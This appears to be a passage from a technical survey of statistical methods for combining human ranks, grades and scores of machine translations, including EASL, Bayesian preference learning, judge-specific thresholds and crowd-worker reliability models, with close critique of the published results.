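### Ranks and grades for the same translations

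A few absolute ratings can fix the level of each segment's scores, if a rating means the same thing on every segment. In a factor graph, each rating adds a factor connected to the translation's quality. With judge noise of 1, a single rating fixes a segment's level only to within about one point on the example's scale. A strict judge's rating also lowers the estimated scores of every translation in the segment, so some models give each judge a separate scale.

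In 2012, Pighin, Màrquez and Formiga collected both ranks and grades for the same translations in *The FAUST Corpus of Adequacy Assessments for Real-World Machine Translation Output*. They used 1,882 English texts that people had typed into the translation website Reverso, ranging from single words to barely intelligible paragraphs. Five systems and a professional translator each translated the texts into Spanish, for a total of 11,292 translations.

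Pighin and colleagues first tried five definitions of "better" on 89 pairs of translations. All five judges agreed on 37% of the pairs when they compared how well each translation preserved the meaning, but on only 24% when they compared fluency or the effort needed to correct the text. The full study therefore used preservation of meaning as its definition.

Each text had six translations, giving 15 possible pairs. Judges compared about six pairs per text, enough to connect all the translations, and a program inferred the rest. If a judge preferred X to Y and Y to Z, the program counted X as better than Z. It merged ties, removed contradictions, and ranked each translation by the number of translations it beat minus the number that beat it. In total, judges made 10,203 of the 28,230 possible comparisons.

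Judges then graded translations as adequate or not. Pighin and colleagues assumed that the professional translation was adequate, along with every translation that had tied with it or beaten it. This settled 6,994 grades without a judge. For the rest, the judges worked down each ranking, and once they found an inadequate translation, the program also marked any translations ranked below it as inadequate. The judges gave 3,862 grades, 34% of the total.

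The saving depends on correct comparisons, since one error can spread to several grades. A single judge did all the comparisons for each text, except for ten texts that all 16 judges ranked. Judges agreed more than at WMT, with a kappa of 0.55 for ranks between the two most active judges and 0.56 for grades between the two judges who graded. As a check, Pighin and colleagues moved every adequate translation above every inadequate one and found a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new ranks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program had derived two thirds of the grades from the ranks.

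An adequate translation of one text can now be placed above an inadequate translation of another, which was not possible from ranks alone, but two adequate translations of different texts still cannot be ordered.

### EASL: scoring several items together

*Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) presents EASL (Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels). A judge sees five items on one screen, which makes them easy to compare, and gives each a score from 0 to 100.

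EASL represents each item with a beta distribution, a curve that exists only between 0 and 1. A normal curve always gives some probability to values beyond the ends of the scale. The beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, which both start at 1, so that every value is equally likely. When a judge gives a score s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the update is

α ← α + s
β ← β + (1 − s)

The item's estimated score is the peak of the curve, (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), and its uncertainty is the curve's variance, αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)).

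The scores of 90, 65 and 79 that translation B received in the first section bring α to 3.34 and β to 1.66. The distribution then peaks at 0.78, and its standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.19.

A plain average of the three scores is also 78, and with these starting values it always matches EASL's estimate. The uncertainty depends only on the number of scores and their average, not on whether the judges agreed, so two scores of 50 give the same curve as a 0 and a 100. EASL therefore doesn't correct for noisy judges. Any gain over separate scoring must come from the other items on the screen or from the choice of items.

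To choose them, the program sorts all items by variance and takes the most uncertain fifth. It gives each of these four partners, drawn at random with a probability proportional to the match quality:

match quality = √(2γ²/c²) × exp(−(Mᵢ − Mⱼ)² / 2c²), with c² = 2γ² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²

M is an item's current score, σ² is its variance, and γ is a constant that Sakaguchi and Van Durme set to 0.1. If each item has three scores so far, an item averaging 80 is about seven times as likely to be paired with one averaging 75 as with one averaging 20.

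Sakaguchi and Van Durme compared EASL with Direct Assessment and with a method that used only the order of the five items. That method also kept a beta distribution for each item. After each comparison, it raised the winner's α and the loser's β, with larger increases when the result was surprising. They ran three experiments with Mechanical Turk workers.

Workers judged how common 150 English verbs are, and the researchers checked the scores against the verbs' frequency in a large collection of texts. Two rounds of EASL matched the true order about as well as three Direct Assessment scores per verb. According to the paper, both methods collected the same number of scores, but the stated 20 screens per round would give EASL 1,000 scores in ten rounds, against 1,500 for Direct Assessment. Thirty screens per round would make the totals equal.

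Workers placed 150 political statements from blog comments on a scale from very conservative (0) to very liberal (100). All three methods produced scores that had a correlation above 0.9 with the average of seven earlier judgements of each statement. Four EASL scores per statement did about as well as six from Direct Assessment. The table shows three of the statements.

| Statement | Earlier judges | Direct Assessment | Order only | EASL |
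|---|---|---|---|---|
| "obama is right" | 92.9 | 90.1 | 74.6 | 90.0 |
| "ebola is a virus" | 50.0 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| "bush kept us safe" | 10.7 | 9.6 | 31.5 | 9.6 |

The scores based only on order cluster towards the middle of the scale. Sakaguchi and Van Durme point out that stretching them wouldn't solve the problem, because a set of only liberal statements would still spread out around the middle. The constant is missing here, as it was in the doctor example.

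*Translation systems.* Workers scored German-to-English translations from ten WMT 2016 systems, comparing five translations of each sentence at a time alongside a human reference translation. EASL needed fewer scores than Direct Assessment to approach the official ranking of the systems. That ranking came from Direct Assessment, so the experiment shows how quickly EASL approaches Direct Assessment's results, not whether those results are correct.

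In this last experiment, the beta distributions represented systems rather than individual translations. Sakaguchi and Van Durme tested scores for single items only on verbs and political statements, which are much shorter than most translations and need no comparison with a foreign text. They estimated the gain at about 50% more items for the same money, but they paid $0.01 per item with every method and did not report how long the judges took.

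Zouhar and colleagues object to EASL for the same reason they object to parametric rankings, but the objection is weaker for EASL because its score is an ordinary average of the judges' scores.

### Learning from the wording

The verdict on one translation may also say something about others that resemble it. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, developed this idea for arguments in online debates, where crowd workers had chosen the more convincing of two. They assumed that how convincing an argument is depends smoothly on measurable features of its text. A Gaussian process expresses the assumption. It is a probability distribution over functions in which two texts with similar features receive similar values. The probability that a judge prefers argument i to argument j is then

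Φ((fᵢ − fⱼ) / √2)

where f is the value of the function for each text and Φ the area under the normal curve. A win for one argument raises the estimate of every similar argument, including arguments that nobody has judged.

In a small example, judges preferred argument 3 to argument 4, while arguments 0, 1 and 2 beat one another in a circle, and no judge compared arguments across the two groups. The model put argument 3 slightly above the three in the circle, with low confidence, a ranking based on the prior and the features. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, predicted that arguments 0 and 1 would beat argument 3, though nothing in the data supported this.

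The real data covered 1,052 arguments on two sides of 16 topics. Simpson and Gurevych trained on 31 of the 32 sides and tested on the remaining one, so the training data contained no comparisons of the arguments in the test. They used about 32,000 linguistic features, such as word sequences and spelling errors, and 300 numbers that summarised the meaning of the words. The table compares their method with the support vector machine and a neural network, given the same features.

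| | Support vector machine | Neural network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data: correct preferences | 79% | 77% | 80% |
| Cleaned data: correlation with reference ranking (Spearman) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| One raw crowd verdict per pair: correct preferences | 70% | 73% | 77% |
| One raw crowd verdict per pair: correlation | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The advantage is larger on rankings than on preferences, and among preferences it is larger on noisy data. Much of the gain in ranking came from treating the preferences as noisy comparisons of hidden values. A version that did this and then trained an ordinary regression on the values reached 0.63 on the cleaned data. The reference rankings are a weak point, because the researchers who built the data calculated them from the crowd's preferences with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. In Simpson and Gurevych's own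 small examples, PageRank handled contradictory preferences badly.

They also tested how few verdicts the method needs. A program started with two pairs and repeatedly added the verdicts on the two pairs whose outcomes it could predict with the least certainty. The Gaussian process reached 70% accuracy after 100 verdicts, and the other two methods had not reached it after 400.

Whether this would work for translations depends on the features. Translation A ("advised the patient to stop taking the medicine") and translation C ("advised the patient to take the medicine") are nearly identical, and a model given only the English would score them almost the same. Simpson and Gurevych saw a milder form of this problem when their model, using only linguistic features, underrated sound arguments because of spelling mistakes and overrated cleanly written ones that took no clear side. Translation features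 would have to compare the source with the translation, as Trevor Cohn and Lucia Specia did in 2013 when they used Gaussian processes to predict translation quality.

The 2018 model assumes that all judges are equally noisy and have the same preferences. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) adds a separate set of preferences for each judge and estimates them together with the consensus. On the argument data, modelling personal preferences improved predictions of the consensus, and modelling the consensus improved predictions for individual judges.

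## A factor-graph model of ratings with a separate scale for each judge

A judge's grade depends on both the quality of the translation and what that judge means by good. Sabek, Yousri and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligent Hybrid Man-Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, proposed a model that infers both. They wanted to estimate translation quality without a human reference, so that post-editors could have the estimate immediately. They proposed probabilistic inference to address the scarcity of human grades and the disagreement between judges about the same sentence.

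The system has two parts. One infers from the grades how much to trust the human evidence about a translation, and the other computes features of the text, such as how well its words line up with the source. A final step combines their outputs into one score.

### From a latent rating to a grade

The model's input is a list of grades, each with the judge who gave it and the translation that received it. The grade l is 0 (bad), 1 (needs moderate effort) or 2 (good). The model assumes that a grade arises in four steps:

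1. The judge has a trait s = u × x, and the translation has a trait t = v × y. Here x and y are numbers that describe the judge and the translation, and u and v are unknown weights.
2. The latent rating r is the product of the two traits plus noise: r ~ N(s × t, β²), a normal distribution with mean s × t and standard deviation β.
3. The judge has two personal cut-off points, b₁ and b₂, which shift a little from one grade to the next: b̃₁ ~ N(b₁, τ²) and b̃₂ ~ N(b₂, τ²).
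4. The grade is 0 if r lies below b̃₁, 1 if it lies between b̃₁ and b̃₂, and 2 if it lies above b̃₂.

The unknowns u, v, b₁ and b₂ each have a normal prior. Sabek and colleagues do not explain what x and y contain. In the simplest reading, both are 1, so each judge has a separate trait s, and t is the latent quality of the translation. A judge with s = 2 then spreads translations twice as widely as a judge with s = 1, and the grades of a judge with s = 0 do not depend on quality.

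If the cut-offs don't shift (τ = 0), the probabilities of the three grades are

P(bad) = Φ((b₁ − st)/β)
P(needs moderate effort) = Φ((b₂ − st)/β) − Φ((b₁ − st)/β)
P(good) = 1 − Φ((b₂ − st)/β)

where Φ is again the area under the normal curve. This is a threshold model. It uses only the order of the grades, so the middle grade need not lie halfway between the other two.

Sabek and colleagues took the threshold model from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), who used it to predict ordered grades from features (ordinal regression). Chu and Ghahramani modelled the latent value with a Gaussian process and used one set of cut-offs for all the grades. Sabek and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with the product of two traits and gave each judge separate cut-offs.

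### What two grades reveal

Suppose judge A's middle grade covers latent ratings from −1.0 to 0.2 and judge B's covers 0.0 to 1.5. Both judges have a trait of 1, so the latent rating is the translation's quality plus noise. The table shows the range in which the quality must lie for each combination of grades if there is no noise.

| | B: bad (below 0.0) | B: middle (0.0 to 1.5) | B: good (above 1.5) |
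|---|---|---|---|
| A: bad (below −1.0) | below −1.0 | contradiction | contradiction |
| A: middle (−1.0 to 0.2) | −1.0 to 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.2 | contradiction |
| A: good (above 0.2) | contradiction | 0.2 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |

If both judges give the middle grade, the quality is between 0.0 and 0.2, a much narrower range than either grade gives alone. Two judges with three grades each can together distinguish five levels of quality if their cut-offs differ, as they do here, but only three if their cut-offs are identical.

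A plain average loses this information. With grades of 0, 1 and 2, two middle grades average 1, and so do a "good" (2) from A and a "bad" (0) from B. In the threshold model, the second pair is a contradiction that only noise can explain. Sabek and colleagues wanted to find such grades so they could discard them or have them re-examined.

How suspicious a contradiction is depends on the noise, β. Suppose β is 0.5 and the prior on quality is 0 ± 1. Two middle grades then give a posterior of 0.10 ± 0.40, with only about a fifth of it between 0.0 and 0.2. Noise alone would produce a "good" from A and a "bad" from B for about 7% of all translations, so this pair gives little reason to discard either grade. If β is 0.05, the same pair would occur about once in 50,000 translations. A "bad" from A, the lenient judge, and a "good" from B, the strict one, would be about that rare even with β at 0.5.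 Sabek and colleagues report neither β nor how improbable a grade must be before they discard it.

An improbable grade may also be correct. For example, if two judges miss the reversed advice in translation C from the first section and a third catches it, the third judge's "bad" is the outlier.

The model must also learn the cut-offs, which takes many grades from each judge. If quality has a standard normal distribution and we ignore noise, A grades 16% of translations bad, 42% middle and 42% good, while B grades 50% bad, 43% middle and 7% good. The model can estimate the cut-offs from these shares, but after 50 grades each, A's upper cut-off and B's lower one are still uncertain by about 0.18, nearly the width of the range between them, from 0.0 to 0.2. Like standardised scores, the shares are misleading if a judge received mostly poor translations, unless other judges have graded enough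 of the same ones.

### A film recommender as the template

The model is close to *Matchbox*, a recommender system that Microsoft researchers had built four years earlier (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2009). *Matchbox* predicted how a user would rate a film from the ratings of other users and films. Sabek and colleagues describe their model largely in the same words and formulas but do not list *Matchbox* in their references.

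In Matchbox each user and each film has a list of K traits. The expected rating multiplies the two lists trait by trait, adds up the products, and adds a bias b:

r ~ N(s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … + s_K t_K + b, β²)

The products represent taste. With two traits, the system learned to place dramas and action films far apart, so the same film could have a high predicted rating for one user and a low one for another. Sabek and colleagues kept only one trait but still used the sum, defining its index k as a judge instead of a trait. Read literally, this would make a translation's latent rating the sum of contributions from all its judges, so it would change whenever another judge graded the translation. This is probably a slip, since the rest of the model has one product for each grade.

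A model with a single trait cannot represent a disagreement that judges of translations often have, over whether accuracy or fluency matters more. For example, suppose translation B is clumsy but accurate, with accuracy 1 and fluency −0.5, and translation C is fluent but wrong, with accuracy −1 and fluency 1. A judge who weights accuracy by 1 and fluency by 0.2 rates B at 0.9 and C at −0.8. A judge with the two weights swapped rates B at −0.3 and C at 0.8. With a single trait, any two judges whose traits are positive put B and C in the same order, so the model must treat their disagreement as noise.

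Matchbox supplies good evidence for personal cut-offs. Stern and colleagues tested it on MovieLens, a public set of 1,000,206 ratings of 3,952 films by 6,040 users, on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal cut-offs improved the predictions so much that even a version without traits, which used only a linear combination of features apart from the cut-offs, beat the best earlier result, a mean absolute error of 0.6927. Stern and colleagues say the cut-offs helped because most users gave only a few of the five grades.

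However, a recommender has to predict the rating a particular user will give. Knowing that a user seldom gives a 1 improves that prediction even if it is no help in judging the film. Estimating a translation's quality requires combining different judges' grades into a better estimate of the translation itself, and the MovieLens test did not measure whether the model does this.

MovieLens also has far more data, with an average of 166 ratings per user and 253 per film. The translations that Sabek and colleagues used had an average of about 0.07 grades each, as shown below.

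Two features of Matchbox that Sabek and colleagues left out would have suited translation. Stern and colleagues let a user's cut-offs drift over time by adding a small amount to their variance at each time step. They meant this for users who give higher ratings just after giving other high ones, but it could also track a judge who becomes stricter or more tired. They also put descriptions of users and films, such as age, occupation and genre, directly into x and y, which helped most with new users. With these descriptions, the system had a lower error after seeing only 5% of a new user's ratings than the earlier method had after seeing 75%. For translations, y could hold the linguistic features, and the graph would then balance them against the grades.

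### The sign of a product

The grades depend on s and t only through their product. A judge trait of 1 and a translation trait of 0.8 give an expected rating of 0.8, and so do −1 and −0.8. If we reverse the sign of every judge trait and every translation trait, all the products stay the same, and every grade is as probable as before. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a translation is good and its judges are normal, or the translation is bad and its judges prefer bad translations.

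The scale is also undetermined, because doubling every s and halving every t leaves the products unchanged. Sparse data make the sign problem worse. If the judges and translations split into two groups with no ratings between them, each group can reverse its signs independently.

Only the prior can distinguish the two solutions, which have opposite signs. If the prior on each judge's trait has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, the probability that a judge has a negative trait is about 0.04%, and the grades then determine the signs of the translations' traits. If the priors for judges and translations are both centred on zero, the two solutions are equally good. Sabek and colleagues do not report the means of their priors.

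In *Training our recommender*, a section of his machine learning textbook, Winn trained a model like Matchbox on 69,983 "like" or "dislike" ratings of 8,032 films by 671 people. With expectation propagation, the posteriors stayed broad and centred on zero because they covered all the mirror images at once. After he removed the symmetry by fixing the positions of two films, the model learned sensible positions and placed films from the same series near one another. Even so, only 158 films (about 2%) had positions with a variance below 0.2 in each trait, although the films had almost nine ratings each on average.

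### Passing messages through a product

Sabek and colleagues drew the model as a factor graph and estimated it with Infer.NET, a Microsoft library that Minka and others wrote for such calculations. For one grade, the messages run as follows:

1. The current beliefs about s and t give a normal curve for their product.
2. The noise adds β² to its variance, which gives the expected range of the latent rating r.
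3. The grade cuts off the parts of the curve outside the interval between the judge's cut-offs. Expectation propagation replaces what is left with a normal curve, as in the previous section.
4. This step also updates the cut-offs. After a surprising "good", for example, the judge's upper cut-off moves down.
5. The new information about r travels back to the product, and from there to s and t.
6. The algorithm repeats these steps until the predicted rating stops changing.

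Expectation propagation fails at step 5. If the product is known to be about 1, then s must be about 1/t, so the distribution has one peak where t is positive and another where t is negative. A normal curve that matches the mean and variance has to cover both peaks, and Stern and colleagues found that the curve's variance would always grow. They therefore used variational message passing at this factor, which fits a normal curve inside one of the peaks. The choice of peak determines the signs of s and t, and without an informative prior it depends on where the algorithm starts.

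The variational message to s has

mean = m⟨t⟩ / ⟨t²⟩ and variance = V / ⟨t²⟩

where m and V are the mean and variance that the grade implies for the product, ⟨t⟩ is the current mean of t, and ⟨t²⟩ is the mean of its square, which equals ⟨t⟩² plus the variance of t. Suppose m and V are both 1. If t is exactly 1, the message to s has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If t is 1 with a variance of 3, then ⟨t²⟩ is 4, and the message has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Less knowledge of the translation has produced a more confident message about the judge.

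Stern and colleagues acknowledge this defect and add that the algorithm reduces the uncertainty each time it updates these messages. *Direct Message Approximation* (2026) describes an extreme form of it, in which variational message passing collapses to point estimates at factors that impose an exact equation, such as a product. The defect matters less for a film recommender, which mainly needs to put the right films at the top. Sabek and colleagues, however, wanted a measure of confidence, and the algorithm makes that confidence too high.

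### From confidence to a final score

For the other half of the system, Sabek and colleagues took three kinds of features from Cunei, a translation program that Aaron Phillips described in 2011. Alignment features measure how likely phrases in the source and the translation are to correspond. Coverage features give the share of words on each side that the other side accounts for. Frequency features include sentence length, average word length and how often a sentence occurs. None of these features requires a parser or a dictionary, so all three kinds work for any pair of languages with enough translated text.

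A log-linear model combines these into one score by adding weighted features on a logarithmic scale. Sabek and colleagues weight the features by the confidence from the inference step. They give three examples of the confidence, but no derivation of it and no formula for the weighting. The table compares those examples with two simple calculations, the share of voters who remain and the same share after adding one imaginary vote to each side.

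| Previous voters | Current voters | Printed confidence | Share remaining | Share with one vote added to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.793 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Neither calculation reproduces the printed figures. The factor graph does not explain them either, because it has no variable for voters who have left. Its posterior depends on the remaining grades, so ten similar grades should leave less uncertainty than nine. The printed confidence is much lower for ten voters than for nine, apparently because ten other voters have left.

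It is also unclear how such a weight improves the score. Suppose two translations have the same features, and ten judges all called the first one good and the second one bad. If confidence measures how settled the votes are, both translations get about the same weight and the same final score, so the judges' preference has no effect. If it measures the inferred quality instead, it should be called a quality estimate, and a translation that nobody has graded has no such estimate of its own. Sabek and colleagues run the inference beforehand on stored translations. They may have meant the features of a new translation to inherit confidence from similar stored ones, but they do not describe how.

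### The test on WMT data

Sabek and colleagues tested the system on the French-to-English and Spanish-to-English news translations from WMT 2007. The judges had used the five-point scales, which the researchers collapsed to three grades without giving the mapping. They trained the inference model on 66% of the votes for each translation, correlated the system's scores with the remaining votes, and averaged over five random splits. For comparison they list METEOR, BLEU, TER and GTM, four automatic metrics that measure how closely a translation matches a human reference. The figures are Spearman correlations.

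| | French to English | Spanish to English |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, phrases of five words | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Alignment features only | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Alignment and coverage features | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Alignment and frequency features | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Full system, phrases of nine words | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| TER (subtracted from 1) | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| GTM | 0.71 | 0.52 |

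Sabek and colleagues conclude that their system correlates better with human judgement than the metrics do. But the runs in their table vary only the features and the phrase length. None of their runs removes the inference step, so the results do not show whether it helps.

The results depended heavily on phrase length. With nine-word phrases, the system did worse than all four metrics for French and only slightly better than METEOR for Spanish. Sabek and colleagues compared five-word and nine-word phrases on the same test data that they used for the final result, so the choice of five words favours their system. Oddly, for Spanish, adding either coverage or frequency features to the alignment features changed the correlation by at most 0.01, but adding both raised it by 0.23.

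#### Seven systems or thousands of translations

The French metric figures come from WMT's own evaluation. Callison-Burch and colleagues report correlations with fluency grades of 0.750 for METEOR, 0.787 for BLEU and 0.714 for both TER and GTM. They calculated these correlations over systems, and the French-to-English news task had seven systems. Sabek and colleagues print the same figures truncated to two decimals.

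A correlation over seven systems is based on very little data. BLEU put the seven in the same order as the fluency grades, except that it ranked SYSTRAN last and the judges ranked it fourth. This one mistake is the only reason the correlation is 0.787 rather than 1. WMT's organisers had already suspected, from the 2006 results, that BLEU underrates rule-based programs such as SYSTRAN. Sabek and colleagues also left out the metric that did best on this task in 2007, which compared the roles that words play in a sentence (who did what to whom) and reached 0.858.

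Sabek and colleagues' Spanish figures match none of the published correlations. For the same four metrics, Callison-Burch and colleagues report correlations of 0.64 to 0.68 with fluency grades and 0.71 to 0.75 with sentence rankings. BLEU's published correlation with the sentence rankings is 0.75, more than twice the 0.35 that Sabek and colleagues give. With the published figures, their lead over the best of the four metrics shrinks from 0.23 to between 0.13 and 0.20.

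Sabek and colleagues say they computed their own correlation over translations. If so, they compare a figure for single translations with figures for whole systems. Their correlation would also be implausibly high, given how little the 2007 judges agreed on grades. Even a perfect estimate of true quality could reach a correlation of 0.94 with a single held-out vote only if 88% of the variance in votes came from real differences between translations.

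There were too few votes for such a test, which needs several votes for the same translation to split into training and test votes. Seven systems each translated 2,007 sentences from French to English, producing 14,049 translations, and judges gave 1,041 adequacy grades, enough to grade about 7% of them once. The Spanish task had 947 grades for the same number of translations. At most 347 French-to-English translations could have had three adequacy grades each. Sabek and colleagues nevertheless write that judges evaluated each translation extensively.

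More probably, their correlation is also over systems. They treat each translation system as a "translator", and the French-to-English judges gave about 150 adequacy grades per system, which is enough to divide. Their more precise figures, 0.942 and 0.885, also suggest this. With seven systems and no ties, the possible averages of five Spearman correlations are 0.007 apart. They include 0.9429 and 0.8857, which match the printed figures when cut off after three decimals. Two arbitrary figures would both match possible averages in this way only about one time in fifty.

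If the correlations are over systems, the comparison is unfair in a different way, because the inference model used two thirds of the judges' votes on the systems it then ranked, while the metrics used none. The proper baseline is a plain average of the same votes. Callison-Burch and colleagues did not test this baseline on split data, but they compared their human measures with one another. The average adequacy grades correlated at 0.96 with the separate sentence rankings for both language pairs, and the average fluency grades at 1.00 for French and 0.96 for Spanish. These correlations use all the grades, so they are somewhat less noisy than a test on a third of the votes, but they still leave little for a model to improve.

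#### The comparison that is missing

Sabek and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in July 2013, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists no other version. They planned a larger evaluation on other texts, but neither it nor any later use of the model on translations seems to have appeared.

Anyone could still test the inference step. The workshop's results page (ACL, 2007) offers the judgement files for download, and they give the judge, sentence, system and score for every grade. A fair test would hold out some judges' grades of translations that others had also graded, then predict them from the remaining grades using a plain average, an average after standardising each judge's grades, and the threshold model. The standardised average matters because WMT's organisers already used it in 2007.

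Personal cut-offs would probably help only modestly on these data, because differences in how judges used the scale explained little of the disagreement in 2007. They are more promising when a few judges each grade many translations and differ mainly in strictness, provided that enough translations have more than one judge to link the scales.

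## Weighting judges by how reliable they are

Personal cut-offs suit grades with only a few levels. For scores from 0 to 100 the usual model is simpler and treats each score as a sum of three terms:

score = quality of the translation + bias of the judge + noise

The bias is a constant for each judge, positive for a lenient judge and negative for a strict one. The noise is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ that differs from judge to judge. Statisticians call 1/σ² the judge's precision. If we know every judge's bias and precision, the best estimate of quality subtracts each judge's bias and averages the results, with the precisions as weights:

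quality = Σ (score − bias)/σ² ÷ Σ 1/σ²

The standard deviation of this estimate is 1/√(Σ 1/σ²).

Suppose three unbiased judges give a translation 70, 72 and 20, and their noise has standard deviations of 5, 5 and 20. Their precisions (the inverse of the variance) are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.0025, so each of the first two scores gets 48.5% of the weight and the third gets 3%. The plain mean is 54, while the weighted mean is about 69, with a standard error of about 3.5.

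### When the outlier is right

Suppose the translation is C from the first section ("The doctor advised the patient to take the medicine"), and only the third judge noticed the dropped negation. The true quality is near 20. The weighted mean is almost 50 points too high, a larger error than the plain mean's, and its stated uncertainty is still 3.5.

The third judge's low weight may also be an artifact of the model. In practice nobody knows the noise levels, so the model estimates them from how far each judge's scores fall from the estimated qualities, which depend mostly on the other judges. Suppose a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 5, like her colleagues', but she alone catches a serious error in one translation out of ten and deducts 50 points for it. Her deviations from the consensus then have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of about 16. The model treats the mean as strictness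 and the standard deviation as noise, and gives her a tenth of a colleague's weight.

Control items protect against this. If the organisers plant an error in a translation, they know which judges ought to mark it down, and they can base the weights on that instead of on agreement. Expert judges help because they miss fewer errors. Error marks help because a colleague can check a marked error, such as the missing *nicht mehr*, against the source in seconds, which isn't possible with a score of 20 alone. Even without marks, organisers can look for scores that are improbable under the model. When the other two scores average 71, a judge with a noise of 20 would score 51 or more points away from that average only about 1% of the time, which is reason enough to ask a fourth judge.

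Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, gave more weight to judges who had marked more errors. They assumed that the errors a professional marks are usually real, but that some professionals find more of them than others. Using nearly 140,000 MQM ratings of segments by 13 professional translators, they simulated many small evaluations and measured how often a second evaluation kept the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first. The weighting brought little or no consistent improvement. This result is about ranking systems, where a single missed negation hardly matters. Nobody seems to have tested the same weights on single translations.

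### Filtering out crowd workers

Direct Assessment has used control items since its early years to exclude workers rather than weight them. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2015), in *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone*, gave Mechanical Turk workers tasks of 100 translations each. Seventy came from translation systems, and the other 30 were control items, made up of ten human reference translations, ten exact repeats and ten deliberately damaged copies of system translations. At least 40 other translations separated each control item from the system translation it was paired with.

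A program damaged translations by deleting a run of words for the adequacy task and by duplicating two words elsewhere in the sentence for the fluency task. The researchers then used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether each worker's scores dropped more between originals and damaged copies than they varied between repeats. They discarded all the work of anyone who did not reach p < 0.05. A second test, for significant differences between the two sets of repeats, removed only two more workers.

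This procedure tests whether workers are consistent with themselves, not with one another, so a worker who alone notices a dropped negation can still pass. But a worker who overlooks a single missing "not" could also pass, because the damage was severe, with a ten-word translation such as A losing four words. Every worker who passes counts equally, so the scores of 70, 72 and 20 would average 54.

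Graham and colleagues repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation for two language pairs. The table shows how much of the work survived.

| Task | Workers | Workers who passed | Scores collected | Scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, adequacy | 319 | 94 | 54,000 | 19,000 |
| Spanish to English, fluency | 102 | 53 | 29,000 | 15,000 |
| English to Spanish, adequacy | 45 | 21 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
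| English to Spanish, fluency | 37 | 21 | 33,000 | 21,000 |

The researchers refused payment only to workers who were almost certainly cheating, for example by clicking at random. For Spanish-to-English adequacy, they paid for 410 tasks but could use only 192, so each usable task cost $1.92 instead of the advertised $0.90. Raising the pay to $1 or more per task substantially increased the share of work that was unusable but still had to be paid for.

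They then standardised the remaining scores. Each task held roughly equal numbers of translations from every system, so a harsh worker lowered all the systems' scores alike. This made standardising safe, but also meant that it changed little. In the English-to-Spanish results, one system rose two places, past rivals whose raw means were about a point higher. With equal numbers of judgements, the new scores separated 70% of the Spanish-to-English system pairs, compared with 20% for WMT's 2012 rankings. For English to Spanish, the figures were 66% and 16%.

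### Estimating each worker's precision

A test based on ten damaged translations per task has little statistical power, so it also removes good workers. *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) compared each crowd worker's scores from WMT 2016 with the final averages. About a third of the workers whose correlation with those averages was above 0.6 had failed the test. Some workers in the Turkish-to-English data had passed with a correlation as low as 0.2.

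Their alternative keeps every worker and estimates a bias and a precision for each. They put all scores on a common scale, then gave translation qualities and biases a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and precisions a gamma prior (a distribution over positive numbers). They used the control items as constraints, requiring a damaged copy to have lower quality than its original and repeats to have about the same quality. They estimated everything with expectation propagation in Infer.NET, as Sabek and colleagues had.

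They tested the model on 560 Turkish-to-English translations scored by 256 workers, two thirds of whom had failed the quality control. The standard was the average of 15 standardised scores from workers who had passed. With five workers per translation, the model's estimates correlated with that standard at 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the plain average of standardised scores. If we treat the standard as exact and use the reliability formula given earlier, a plain average would need seven or eight workers to reach 0.72, so the model saves about two of every seven judgements.

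The standard is a consensus, though, so a worker who alone caught an error would count as wrong in this test. The result therefore shows that the model recovers the majority view with fewer scores. The model also failed on one worker, who had given 0 to every translation in one task and mostly 100 to the others, a pattern that a constant bias plus normal noise cannot describe.

Otani, Nakazawa and colleagues (2016), in *IRT-based Aggregation Model of Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons for Evaluating Machine Translations*, estimated reliability from comparisons instead of scores. They borrowed item response theory, the statistics behind academic tests. A translation system is the student, and each test question asks a judge whether the system's translation of a sentence beats a fixed baseline translation. The system earns full credit for a win and partial credit for a tie. The probability of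 a win is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is how hard the baseline is to beat on that sentence, and a is the judge's sensitivity. The same formula with a lower value of b gives the probability of at least a tie. With b at 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1.7, raising a system's ability from 0 to 1 raises its chance of winning from 30% to 70%. With a sensitivity of 0.3 the chance rises only from 46% to 54%, so that judge's verdicts carry little information and have little effect on the estimates.

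Otani and colleagues replaced the verdicts of some judges in the WMT 2013 data with random ones and measured how well each method still recovered TrueSkill's scores on the original data. The figures are correlations for Spanish to English.

| Share of random judges | Item response model | Hopkins and May | Expected Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.904 |
| 30% | 0.879 | 0.864 | 0.841 |
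| 50% | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.761 |

The advantage is real but small, even when half the judges answer at random. One reason may be that, as sensitivity falls to zero, the formula predicts equal numbers of wins and losses and no ties, whereas the simulated judges declared ties a third of the time.

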